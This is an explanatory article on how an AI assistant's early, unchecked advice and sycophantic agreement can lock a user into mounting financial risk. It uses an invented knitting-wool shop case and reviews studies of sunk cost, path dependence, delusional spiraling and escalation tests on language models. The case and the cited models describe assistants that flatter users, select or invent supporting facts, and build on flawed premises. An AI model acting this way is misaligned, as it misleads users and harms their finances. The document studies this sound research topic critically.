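# How early AI advice can commit users to growing risk over long interactions

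## What it means for early advice to lock a user in

People consult AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude on decisions that take weeks or months to play out, such as changing jobs or starting a business. The person acts on the first reply and comes back with the result, and the assistant then builds on its first reply without re-examining it. If that reply rested on a mistaken assumption, the person can end up with far more at stake than at the start, even though no single piece of advice looked foolish. Psychologists and economists have long studied how people and organisations get stuck in failing ventures, but research on how AI advice can contribute is much newer.

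In an invented example of lock-in, Karin dyes knitting wool at home and has sold some at a weekend market. She asks an assistant whether to open an online shop. The assistant does not ask how much she sold, at what price, or whether the buyers were friends. It confidently says yes, telling her that hand-dyed wool is popular, that her market sales prove demand, and that a shop is cheap to start. Karin pays for a shop site and a first batch of stock.

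A month later she writes that she has had a few orders, mostly from people she knows. The assistant replies that new shops start slowly and that her pictures, taken on the kitchen table, don't show the colours well, so she pays a photographer.

Orders barely increase. Karin writes that she is sure the wool would sell if more people saw it, and the assistant agrees, since good pictures are no use without visitors. She connects the assistant to her advertising account, and over the next two weeks it writes the advertisements, picks the audiences and spends the budget she set.

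A few visitors buy, but Karin pays so much for wool in small lots that she loses money on every order. The assistant points out that wool is far cheaper in bulk. Karin takes out a loan for her largest purchase so far, enough undyed wool to fill a spare room, but sales don't increase.

Each reply makes sense given the one before it, but they all assume that strangers will buy this wool at a price that covers its cost, and nobody has checked this since the first day. This assumption is the *premise*, an early assumption that later advice or actions depend on. *Premise revision* would mean going back to it, finding it doubtful and changing the plan. Karin's second message already gave a reason to do this, because orders from acquaintances are poor evidence of whether strangers will buy.

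The story has four steps, and any of them might fail to happen in a real conversation:

1. The assistant commits early. It recommends the shop before it knows who bought the wool.
2. The user acts, and so invests. Karin pays for the site and the stock.
3. The assistant builds on its own earlier words. Its advice on pictures, advertising and bulk wool all presupposes the shop.
4. The stakes rise and nobody reopens the premise. Karin ends with a loan, and the question of demand is still where it was on the first day.

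### The early answer and the money that follows it

The confident yes can work as an anchor. *Anchoring* happens when the first figure or answer a person sees influences their later judgments. After the yes, the user may blame slow sales on the pictures instead of doubting the shop. Liu (2026), in *Bounded Minds, Generative Machines*, argues that a single confident reply can anchor a user, and that agreement over many turns can narrow what the user considers even when no reply contains a factual error. The article sets out a research programme but reports no experiment, so the argument still needs testing.

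Once Karin has paid the photographer, the fee is a *sunk cost*, which is money, time or effort already spent that she cannot recover. In standard economic reasoning, it should not affect her next decision, because it is gone whether she continues or stops. But sunk costs often do affect people's decisions. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent nine tenths of a research budget on a plane invisible to radar. A competitor then brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last tenth to finish the plane. When other students were told that the project had not yet begun and the same final sum would pay for it, only 10 of 60 would go ahead.

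The same researchers also tested the idea with real money. A theatre's ticket seller gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with about 3.3 for those who got the discount. This is weaker evidence than the airline answers because each group had fewer than twenty people, the difference was statistically significant only in a test that looked for an effect in one direction, and it had disappeared by the second half of the season.

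They also found that students who had already paid for most of the plane put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, while those who had paid nothing put it at 34. Karin is the assistant's main source on how the shop is doing. If paying makes her more hopeful, she may make the shop sound healthier than it is, and the assistant would then base its advice on her account.

Karin borrows for bulk wool after three disappointing results. This is *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Sunk cost is only one explanation. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025), which tested a language model for the same behaviour, also lists the sense that a project is nearly finished and a feeling of personal responsibility for the original choice. Responsibility doesn't fit Karin's case neatly, because the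 assistant confidently approved her idea. The evidence that it causes escalation is also uncertain for people deciding alone. The psychologist Barry Staw introduced this explanation in a 1976 experiment, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat his work, one with mixed results and one that failed.

### What the model reads before it answers

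By default, a language model generates each reply only from the text it is given, so the software around it resends the conversation every time, including the model's own replies. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) writes a conversation as τ = (U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, …), where U₁ is the user's first message and A₁ is the assistant's first reply. The model computes A₄, the advice to buy in bulk, from U₁, A₁, U₂, A₂, U₃, A₃ and U₄. The assistant's yes on the first day is part of the input to every later reply, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess based on little information. Some products shorten or summarise old messages when a conversation grows long, and some store notes about the user, which can carry a mistaken assumption into a new conversation as easily as a useful preference.

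Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined how rereading their own earlier replies affects models in real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked for code using a data-analysis method called UMAP, then later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from the old code that was a bug in the new code. It wrote correct code when it couldn't see its earlier reply. The researchers call this problem context pollution. Another model, acting as judge, flagged it in 104 of 729 replies (about 14%) by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, across 59 of 150 conversations. Most commonly, the model kept following an assumption or task from an earlier reply when the user's new message called for something else.

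To test whether the length of the text alone caused the errors, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 flagged errors they retested came back. A second attempt might have avoided some of them anyway, but hardly all, so the content of the earlier replies looks like the cause. The 14% does not apply to a case like Karin's, because more than a third of the user messages in the study's conversations made sense on their own, while each of hers depends on what came before.

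Rereading does not by itself prevent a correction, since the evidence against the premise is in the same text. The difficulty is finding it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. In Karin's conversation nobody points back to the first turn. (A *turn* is one message from the user together with the assistant's reply.)

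In her third turn, she says she is sure the wool would sell if people saw it, and the assistant agrees, though the orders so far give little reason to. This is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. It adds to the pressure from rereading old replies, but it starts from the user's words, so an assistant that wasn't sycophantic could still carry its own first mistake forward.

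In that turn the assistant also starts to run the advertising itself, which makes it an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task through many actions. Karin no longer approves each action based on the premise. The results of those actions, such as visitor counts and a half-spent budget, become part of the text the model reads before it acts again.

### From a path to a lock-in

*Path dependence* means that early events, even small ones, change which later outcomes are likely. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled this formally in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He considered technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that early chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient.

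*Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) applies the idea to organisations and divides the process into three phases. At first there are many options, and nobody can foresee which choices will matter. Then one choice starts a self-reinforcing process in which each step makes the next more attractive and the alternatives dwindle. The final phase is *lock-in*, when leaving the path has become difficult or unlikely, whether or not the path is good.

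Karin's story fits this outline. On the first day she could have opened the shop, kept to the market, or listed a few skeins on someone else's site to see who bought them. Each payment then made the next one more worthwhile, because photographs are useful only if people see them, and visitors bring in more profit when the stock costs less. After the loan, the wool is worth little to her unless she sells it through the shop, and the repayments leave her no money to try anything else.

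Path dependence could fit this case too easily. Sydow and his co-authors warn that if "history matters" were the whole definition, every human activity would count as path dependent. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020), a later reply to critics, adds that such processes are the exception and that a path can bring real advantages until circumstances change. The theory concerns organisations, so applying it to one person and a chatbot is an analogy. To establish more than an analogy, a study would have to show self-reinforcement, meaning that an early recommendation makes later advice and spending in the same direction more likely.

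A study of that kind has to look at a *trajectory*, meaning the whole sequence of turns or agent steps and what the user or agent did along the way. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, define it similarly and stress that the record of messages is only part of the trajectory. Karin's loan belongs to her trajectory, but the assistant knows of it only if she mentions it. Li, Jiang and Liu argue that replies that would each pass inspection can together leave a user worse off. They present this as a possibility to investigate, without claiming that it happens in every system.

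### Persistence, insistence and carried error

Spending more money after poor results is not necessarily a mistake. Many shops start slowly, and a weak first month may be bad luck. Persisting is justified when the future benefits outweigh the future costs, regardless of what has already been spent. One way to check is to imagine a newcomer who takes over the shop as it stands and knows the sales figures but has no memory of having paid. If it would be sensible for that person to buy the advertising, Karin may sensibly buy it too. The calculation includes what the wool would fetch in a clearance sale but not the photographer's fee, which is already spent.

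A user who goes against the assistant's advice can produce the same record. If the assistant had urged Karin in the second turn to find out whether strangers would pay her price, and she had hired the photographer anyway, the escalation would have been her own. Models can resist such a user, at least in a simple test. In one experiment by Barkett and colleagues, an executive proposed putting more money into a division that had done badly since his first investment, and the model, acting as his consultant, never endorsed the plan. Real conversations will often be less clear-cut, for instance when an assistant warns once and then helps with every later payment.

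An assistant carries the error forward when it recommends the next payment because it assumed in earlier replies that there was demand. To tell whether this happened, one would need to know whether Karin would still have borrowed the money if the assistant had first replied "find out who will buy it", or had returned to the point later. The transcript alone rarely shows this, because users are also influenced by their own hopes and other advisers. As Li and colleagues point out, an assistant may contribute to a change in a user, respond to it, or both. They also caution against treating every change as harm, because good advice is supposed to change what people do.

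People who spend many turns trying to extract harmful content from a model, such as instructions for a weapon, fall outside the subject. They deliberately steer the conversation toward that content, whereas Karin wants sound advice and believes she is getting it.

### What each kind of evidence can test

The evidence on the four steps comes from fields that have mostly worked apart, and each method reaches a different part of the process.

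| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether steps that each look sensible can add up to a bad path | How often this happens |
| Investment experiments on people and on models | Whether stakes rise after bad results | What changes when an assistant gave the first advice |
| Experiments on people who receive advice | Whether users act on an early answer and stay with it | What they would do over months, with their own savings |
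| Experiments on chat models | Early commitment, and building on earlier words | How real users would respond along the way |
| Records of AI agents at work | Building on earlier actions, and whether the agent reopens a premise | What a person would invest on the strength of the advice |
| Usage data and chat logs | How often such patterns appear in ordinary use | What users did outside the chat |
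| Reported cases | The whole sequence, for one person | Whether the advice caused the outcome |

No known study covers all four steps together, and the most precise methods are designed in a way that prevents it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* uses counterfactual replay, which reruns a finished conversation with one part changed to see what that part caused. The paper changes the assistant's earlier replies and keeps the user's messages the same. This isolates the effect of the model's own words on its final answer, but excludes any effect that passes through the user. In Karin's case, much of the effect would pass through her, because she would not have written her second message, about a shop with a handful of orders, if she had not first paid to open one.

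## How sensible steps can add up to a bad path: the formal models

### The online shop in numbers

Suppose Karin's shop will pay her 60,000 if the premise about demand is true, and nothing if it is false. To get the 60,000, she has to complete all four stages, which cost 40,000 in total: 2,000 for the site and first stock, 6,000 for photographs, 12,000 for advertising and 20,000 for bulk wool.

After the assistant confidently says yes, she puts the chance that the premise is true at 0.7. Her expected gain, meaning the average result over many such ventures, is 0.7 × 60,000 − 40,000 = +2,000, so opening the shop is reasonable, but only by a small margin. If she put the chance at 0.6, she would expect to lose 4,000.

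Two stages later, she has spent 8,000 and orders have barely increased, which lowers the chance of success to 0.4. Excluding the sunk 8,000, the expected value of continuing is 0.4 × 60,000 − 32,000 = −8,000, so she should stop.

Instead she pays for advertising. Suppose she learns nothing new from the campaign, so her chance of success stays at 0.4. Only the wool is left to buy, and the expected gain from buying it is 0.4 × 60,000 − 20,000 = +4,000, so she should now go on. She would lose 20,000 for certain by stopping here, compared with an average loss of 16,000 over the whole venture if she buys the wool. She would have lost 8,000 if she had left after the photographs.

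Because Karin didn't exit earlier, it is now rational for her to continue. She is locked in, but her last step involves no fallacy. Unlike the students in Arkes and Blumer's airline experiment, she can ignore every sunk cost and still be right to borrow. Someone who examined only the loan would approve it and miss the mistake she made one stage earlier.

The chance she needs at each stage is the remaining cost divided by 60,000, and it falls with every payment.

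| Next payment | Already spent | Still to pay | Chance needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and first stock | 0 | 40,000 | 67% |
| Photographs | 2,000 | 38,000 | 63% |
| Advertising | 8,000 | 32,000 | 53% |
| Bulk wool | 20,000 | 20,000 | 33% |

News that lowers her chance of success to 40% is enough to stop her if she and the assistant weigh it before she pays for the advertising, but not if they weigh it just before she buys the wool. Checking demand on the first day would have been worth the most. With a sure answer, she would open the shop only if it was going to succeed, for an average gain of 0.7 × 20,000 = 14,000 instead of 2,000. She could have paid up to 12,000 for that answer, and she could have got part of it for free by asking who bought the wool at the market.

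The trap only works if the chance stays above a third and the money can't be recovered. In Karin's story the advertising also went badly, which might lower the chance. And if somebody offered her 5,000 for the half-built shop just before she bought the wool, selling would be better than going on.

### How an early accident can last

Karin's lock-in comes from a fixed list of costs. Models of path dependence cover a more general case, in which each step changes the odds of the next. The simplest is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw has a 1/2 chance of being red. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw rises to 2/3. After a second red, it rises to 3/4.

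The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely with this starting urn. Drawing a red ball first raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 1/2 to 3/4, while the thousandth draw has little effect because it adds one ball to about a thousand.

The urn is path dependent, but it never locks in completely, because blue balls are still drawn. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* contrasts Pólya's urn with Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds balls of the other colour. This small change removes the influence of the early draws, so the share of red returns to one half. By analogy, an assistant that regularly brought up the alternatives to the shop might keep its first answer from deciding the outcome.

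In Arthur's models one option can take over entirely. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines people replacing an old machine with one of two new technologies, A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they choose in random order. If an A-lover's preference is worth 10 points and every earlier adopter improves a technology by 2 points, even A-lovers do better with B once it is more than five adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses B, so its lead keeps growing.

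Until that moment the lead moves up and down at random, and Arthur shows that it is certain to reach one of the two tipping points eventually. Everyone in the model knows what both technologies offer at the time and picks the better one, so the outcome can be inefficient even if nobody chooses foolishly. The takeover requires continued improvement. If the benefits of further adoption level off, the two technologies can share the market.

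### The objection that avoidable lock-in is rare

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that people have moved too easily from "history matters" to "we are stuck with the wrong choice". They accept that early choices have lasting effects. Some of those effects do no harm, and others are regrettable, though nobody could have known better at the time. They count as real failures only the cases where a better course was known and feasible but people didn't take it.

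Liebowitz and Margolis test the idea on one of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B is better once many people use it. If adopters know this and expect many others to follow, they can all choose B from the start. Even if most don't know it, someone who does can profit by getting the others to adopt B. With a hundred expected adopters, an owner of B could spend up to 2,090 on winning over the early ones, while an owner of A could spend up to 1,450. Avoidable lock-in therefore requires that somebody knows enough to choose correctly and nobody acts on it, conditions that they call very restrictive.

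Their main historical case is the home video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Then RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which recorded for longer. VHS was outselling Betamax within months, so Sony's long head start had not locked buyers in. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later wrote that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets, though they added that less is known outside markets.

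The objection is a good reason not to assume that every user who follows early advice is trapped, but it applies less well to Karin. Liebowitz and Margolis count a loss as avoidable if a better course was open at some point in the past, even if none is open now. Karin's loss is avoidable in this sense because she could see that orders were disappointing before she paid for advertising. Their remedy relies on someone who knows of the better course and gains by stepping in. The photographer, the advertising company and the wool supplier all earn more if she carries on. The assistant is the obvious candidate because it has read her sales reports and sells her nothing, but it also supplied the premise.

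### A conversation that feeds a false belief

The 0.7 chance in the shop calculation was an assumption. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a conversation can produce such a number. The paper is about "delusional spiraling", in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. The model needs only a question with two possible answers. The paper uses whether vaccines are safe, but the question could also be whether strangers will buy Karin's wool. Suppose that in fact they won't.

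The user begins undecided, at 50%. This starting belief is her prior. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 60% sure of demand, she says there is demand in 60% of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot chooses what to report. With probability π (the Greek letter pi, here a measure of sycophancy) it reports whatever most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
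4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the factor is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. One reply in favour of demand takes her from 50% to 60%, and a second takes her to 69%.

The chatbot only agrees with the user's latest opinion, with no plan to persuade her, but its agreement makes her more likely to state the same opinion again.

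Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise in confidence in the false answer over the conversation. They call it catastrophic if that confidence reaches 99% within 100 rounds. If each reply shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, reaching 99% takes twelve more replies for the false answer than against it.

They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened; the settings imply a rate below 1%. The rate rose with π, was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and reached one half at π = 1. At π = 1, the replies contain no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of one answer or the other by chance. The same settings imply about a 74% chance that the user becomes certain of the answer the first reply supports. That is close to the figure for the first ball in Pólya's urn, but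 here each later reply multiplies the odds by as much as the first did, so the user's belief continues to certainty.

A comparison chatbot made up replies at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also produced false certainty, but less often at every level of π above zero. The extra harm therefore comes from fitting replies to the user's opinion.

Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth helps but doesn't solve the problem, because a flattering chatbot can still choose which of its two facts to mention. When the user states the false belief, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports it, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. If the chatbot always flatters, a user who is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood still drifts back towards the truth on average, but the selected facts push a more confident user further away. Three misleading replies in a row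 at the start are enough to take a user past that point.

Chandra and colleagues also modeled a user who had been warned. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and she estimated π during the conversation from how often the replies agreed with her. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A chatbot that flattered her using only true facts did more damage than one that made things up, probably because selection among real facts is harder to detect.

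The remaining risk to a warned user is small. A standard statistical bound implies that a user who starts undecided and understands how her evidence arises will reach 99% certainty of a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99. For the warned user, this limit holds on average over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible at the start. Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small, but point out that a small rate among a billion users still affects many people.

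### Which assumptions carry the result

The unwarned user's risk is large because she makes one mistake, which is to treat selected evidence as a fair sample. The philosopher Pruss (2012) explains in a blog post that there is no guaranteed way to lead someone to a false belief if they correctly judge how likely each piece of evidence is. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, isolate the mistake in a simpler model. Their chatbot offers examples that would be typical if the user's guess were right, and the user treats them as independent evidence. The average belief across many users doesn't change, but each user grows more certain of their first guess.

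Real people seem to make this mistake, at least in a short game. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found it. Only 5.9% did when the examples came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no special instructions about which to choose. Yet the GPT-5.1 group's confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 over three rounds, while it fell by 57 points among people who saw random numbers. The game took about five minutes and nothing was at stake, so it is weak evidence of how long such confidence would last if people faced real losses.

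The results also depend heavily on π. Chandra and colleagues put it at 50% to 70% for leading models, citing a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths report from the same study that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases, but switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. Neither figure directly measures π, but the gap between them matters because, in the version where the chatbot can make things up, a false belief can sustain itself only if π is above one in six (about 16.7%). Below that, even a user who is convinced of the falsehood hears more evidence for the truth than against it, and tends to recover. Some spirals still occur at π = 0.1 because the definition counts anyone who reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, including those who later change their minds.

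Another assumption is that the user learns about the world only from the chatbot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) offers a rival model in which the user's belief also tends to return to its usual level. The opposing push equals how strongly the assistant echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys flattery. If this product is below a critical value, the belief returns to normal. Above it, the belief settles at one of two extremes, and a slight initial leaning can decide which. Strong outside evidence can still bring the user back from that extreme. The paper derives the critical value mathematically and does not measure it in real conversations.

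Karin does get outside evidence, because the assistant can't choose how many orders arrive. But it can explain the number away, for instance by blaming the pictures, and neither model includes this. There is some evidence outside the models that influence runs in both directions. In chat logs of real spirals, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that two-way influence fitted the messages better than influence from user to chatbot alone.

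The 99% threshold suits delusions, but Karin needs much less certainty to spend money. If each validating reply shifted her belief as much as in Chandra and colleagues' model, two would raise her confidence from 50% to 69%, just past the 67% at which opening the shop looks worthwhile. When poor orders lower it to 40%, two more would raise it to 60%, above the 53% she needs to pay for advertising. After that payment, the costs alone can keep her going, even if the flattery stops. So a user could miss the chance to get out because of modest overconfidence, without being deluded.

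The models show how this can happen, but not how often it does. Changing π alone moves the rate of catastrophic spirals from under 1% to 50%, and nobody has measured π in long conversations about a business or a career. Estimating the frequency would also require data on how close users are to breaking even when they ask for advice, how much of their money they could get back, and how strongly a disappointing month changes their minds.

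## The classic investment experiment, on people and on language models

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how people react to a disappointing result, often with Staw's 1976 experiment. Other researchers have repeated it with new participants, and Barkett, Long and Kröger gave it to a language model. The experiment tests the last step of Karin's story, in which the stakes rise despite bad news.

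### Two divisions and a second chance to invest

Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a case about a company whose profits were falling. Each student played a financial executive who had to give all 10 million dollars of research and development money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. The case included past financial results for both.

The story then moved forward five years. Some students read that the division with the extra money had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and others read the opposite. All of them then divided another 20 million between the two divisions as they liked. Staw recorded how much went to the division that had received the first 10 million.

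He also varied who was responsible for the first choice. Some students made it themselves, explained it briefly in writing and put their names on the case materials. The rest read that another financial officer had made it, so they decided only how to divide the 20 million.

Students who had picked a division and then seen it fail gave it 13.07 million on average, while those who had inherited a failing division gave it 9.43 million. After good results the averages were closer together, at 9.18 million for students who had chosen the division and 8.35 million for those who had inherited it.

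Staw attributed the 13.07 million to self-justification. Cutting the division's funding would mean admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the first choice right. Students who inherited a failing division or whose own choice succeeded have no mistake to defend, so only the group whose own choice failed should invest more than the other three. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the effect of bad results depends on who made the first choice.

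Nobody knows the correct way to divide the 20 million. A struggling division might need research money more than a healthy one, so giving it 13.07 million isn't irrational in itself. The evidence for escalation is that students who saw the same figures, but after somebody else had made the first choice, gave 3.64 million less.

Even that comparison has a weakness. Students who choose for themselves presumably pick the division they believe in, while those who inherit a choice get one at random. The first group might give their division more money simply because they still think it is the better one.

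### What later repeats found

Ten years later, Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran only the condition in which people had made a choice and then seen it fail, and observed no escalation. Participants either cut the failing division's funding or gave the two divisions similar amounts, depending on their personality test scores.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated all four conditions in Polish. They recruited 425 people and analysed 365, after dropping those who rushed through the survey or took more than 50 minutes. Participants gave more to a division that had done well, and it made no detectable difference whether they had chosen it themselves. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. However, the researchers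 left out the written explanation of the first choice, so participants might have felt less responsible.

They also list several earlier attempts with mixed results. One team found escalation in simulated management decisions, while Armstrong and colleagues did not find it in marketing decisions. In another study, it appeared among German participants but not Chinese ones.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) reports the result most favourable to Staw, using his materials with 400 people recruited online. Participants gave more to a division they had chosen themselves than to one they had inherited, with averages of 8.41 million against 6.99 million after bad results and 11.49 million against 9.02 million after good results. But they again gave more after good results than after bad ones, the opposite of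 what Staw found, and there was no sign of the interaction between choice and results that self-justification predicts.

FORRT's atlas of replications leaves this study out, so the evidence for Staw's finding is slightly stronger than the atlas suggests. But neither of the two large replications supported his best-known claim, that people invest most in their own failures.

The weaker claim that people favour whatever they chose has some support. Self-justification can't fully explain this, because the gap between chosen and inherited divisions was 2.47 million after good results, when there was nothing to justify, and only 1.42 million after bad ones. A lasting belief in one's first choice would explain both gaps. The 1.42 million gap is also uncertain. It is about twice its standard error, so it is statistically significant on its own but not after the usual correction for comparing four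 groups.

The same team tested the effect of responsibility in a different task. They asked 568 people to imagine a 10-dollar bet that a bus would arrive soon, which they had either started themselves or taken over from a friend. Contrary to an earlier study, people who imagined starting the bet were not reliably more willing to continue it.

If the company result carries over to Karin, she would become more cautious after poor sales, but less so than a newcomer would. The participants gave their own failing division about a fifth more than others gave an inherited one. A bias of this size could still change a close decision, such as whether to pay for advertising when the chance of success is just below the 53% she needs.

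### Money that is already gone

Staw's experiment can't show whether sunk costs affect people, because the company has already spent the first 10 million in all four conditions. Other experiments vary the amount spent. In *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 measurements from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence that past spending affects decisions. They treat the sunk-cost effect as only one cause of escalation, citing a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues of the many factors researchers have proposed.

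Roth and colleagues separate two kinds of decision that earlier work had often mixed together: whether to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and whether to put more money into an unfinished project. A past payment influences the first kind of decision less as time passes, which fits what Arkes and Blumer saw among theatre-goers.

Karin is deciding whether to put more money into a project, and there is less reason to expect that the pull to invest more will fade in such cases. Roth and colleagues describe a 1977 experiment in which Staw and Fox had people make several investment decisions in a row. Participants invested significantly more in the third round than in the second.

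Some of what looks like a sunk-cost effect may be sound reasoning. In a 1990 experiment by Garland, people's willingness to continue a project rose steadily with the share of the budget they had already spent. But a project usually costs less to finish when more of its budget has been spent, which is why Karin could reasonably buy the wool once she had paid for everything else. Arkes and Blumer's airline question avoids this problem because the final payment is the same whether or not the company has already spent the rest.

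Evidence for the sunk-cost effect is less consistent in decisions with real consequences than in imagined cases. Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at varying prices, and those who had paid more did not use it more. In a computer treasure hunt, most players ignored what they had spent to reach an island when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in imagined cases and the reverse effect in real choices.

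However, in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), 23% of people who had worked to earn a lottery kept it when offered a plainly better one in exchange. The researchers estimate that people's tendency to overvalue things because they own them explains only about a third of the effect.

Roth and colleagues found no support for the idea that people familiar with economic decisions are less prone to the effect. The effect was stronger among students and young adults than among older people, so experiments on students may overstate its strength in the general public. But young people don't always escalate, as more than two thirds of Białek and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 26.

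### A language model as the investor

Barkett and colleagues ran four studies with a total of 6,500 trials on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The first study follows Staw's design, with 500 trials in each of the four conditions. In half the trials, the model chose which division would receive the first 10 million. In the other half, it took over from a predecessor whose choice the researchers had set at random. In every trial, the model then read the results and split 20 million between the divisions.

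| Average given to the first division, in millions of dollars (out of 20) | Staw's students | Dhanda and colleagues' participants | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choice, bad results | 13.07 | 8.41 | 4.65 |
| Inherited choice, bad results | 9.43 | 6.99 | 5.18 |
| Own choice, good results | 9.18 | 11.49 | 14.41 |
| Inherited choice, good results | 8.35 | 9.02 | 14.19 |

After bad results, o4-mini gave slightly less money to a division it had chosen earlier than to one it had inherited, the reverse of Staw's result. Its allocations also depended much more on the results than people's did. It gave a division it had chosen almost 10 million more after good results than after bad ones, while Dhanda and colleagues' participants gave about 3 million more.

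Barkett and colleagues call this behaviour "rational divestment". The model clearly didn't escalate, but it's harder to say whether it divided the money well, because the best division is unknown. An investor who reacts too strongly to recent results can abandon a good project too early. An assistant that did the same might tell Karin to close her shop after one slow month.

The difference between 4.65 and 5.18 million deserves little weight. It is statistically clear mainly because the model's answers varied little between trials. After bad results, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) was about 1 million, compared with about 5 million among people. All 500 trials also sampled the same model, so they are not equivalent to testing 500 people.

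The prompts differed in another way that could explain the gap. When the model had made the first choice itself, the researchers told it that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. They left this warning out when the model had inherited the choice. The warning alone might have made it more careful with a failing division.

The model may also have recognised the experiment. Researchers have been discussing Staw's study for decades, and Barkett and colleagues kept its two divisions, sums of money and dates of 1967 and 1972. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows how much this can matter. He tested gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable weights, on a famous experiment in which people go along with a group's obviously wrong answer. The model went along with the group in 83% of trials when the prompt named the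 experiment, but never when the prompt presented the task as routine. Nobody has checked whether recognition would push o4-mini towards Staw's result or away from it.

A more basic difference from a conversation like Karin's is that the second investment question requires the model to compare the two divisions again, with new figures for both. Karin asks about pictures, advertising and the price of wool. She never asks the model to compare keeping the shop with closing it, and she has no figures for closing it. The first study therefore shows that a model can drop a failing plan when someone asks it to choose again and gives it clear evidence, but not that it would question the plan unprompted.

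### The model as adviser

In the second study, the model's role is closer to an assistant's. It acts as a consultant to an executive who has already invested the 10 million on his own and now asks about his plan for the next 20 million. He proposes either to put it into the same division or to switch to the other one.

The paper reports how often the model "supported" escalation:

| Results of the first investment | Executive wants to stay | Executive wants to switch |
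|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.6% | 85.8% |
| Bad | 0% | 12.6% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure. If they show how often the model agreed with the executive, then it almost always opposed more money for a division that was doing well and usually favoured moving the money to one that was declining. That would contradict the first study, where the same model gave most of the money to the successful division.

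If the percentages instead show how often the model recommended the original division, 85.8% makes sense, because the model was recommending a successful investment over a switch. But it would have recommended that division in only 5.6% of trials when the executive wanted to keep investing in it. Neither reading gives a sensible pattern in all four conditions.

Under both readings, the model never backed more money for a failing division (the 0%). But it almost never backed more money for a successful one either, so it may have rejected the executive's proposal for some reason other than the bad results. This makes the study weaker evidence that a model will oppose a user who wants to escalate.

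### Two models talking to each other

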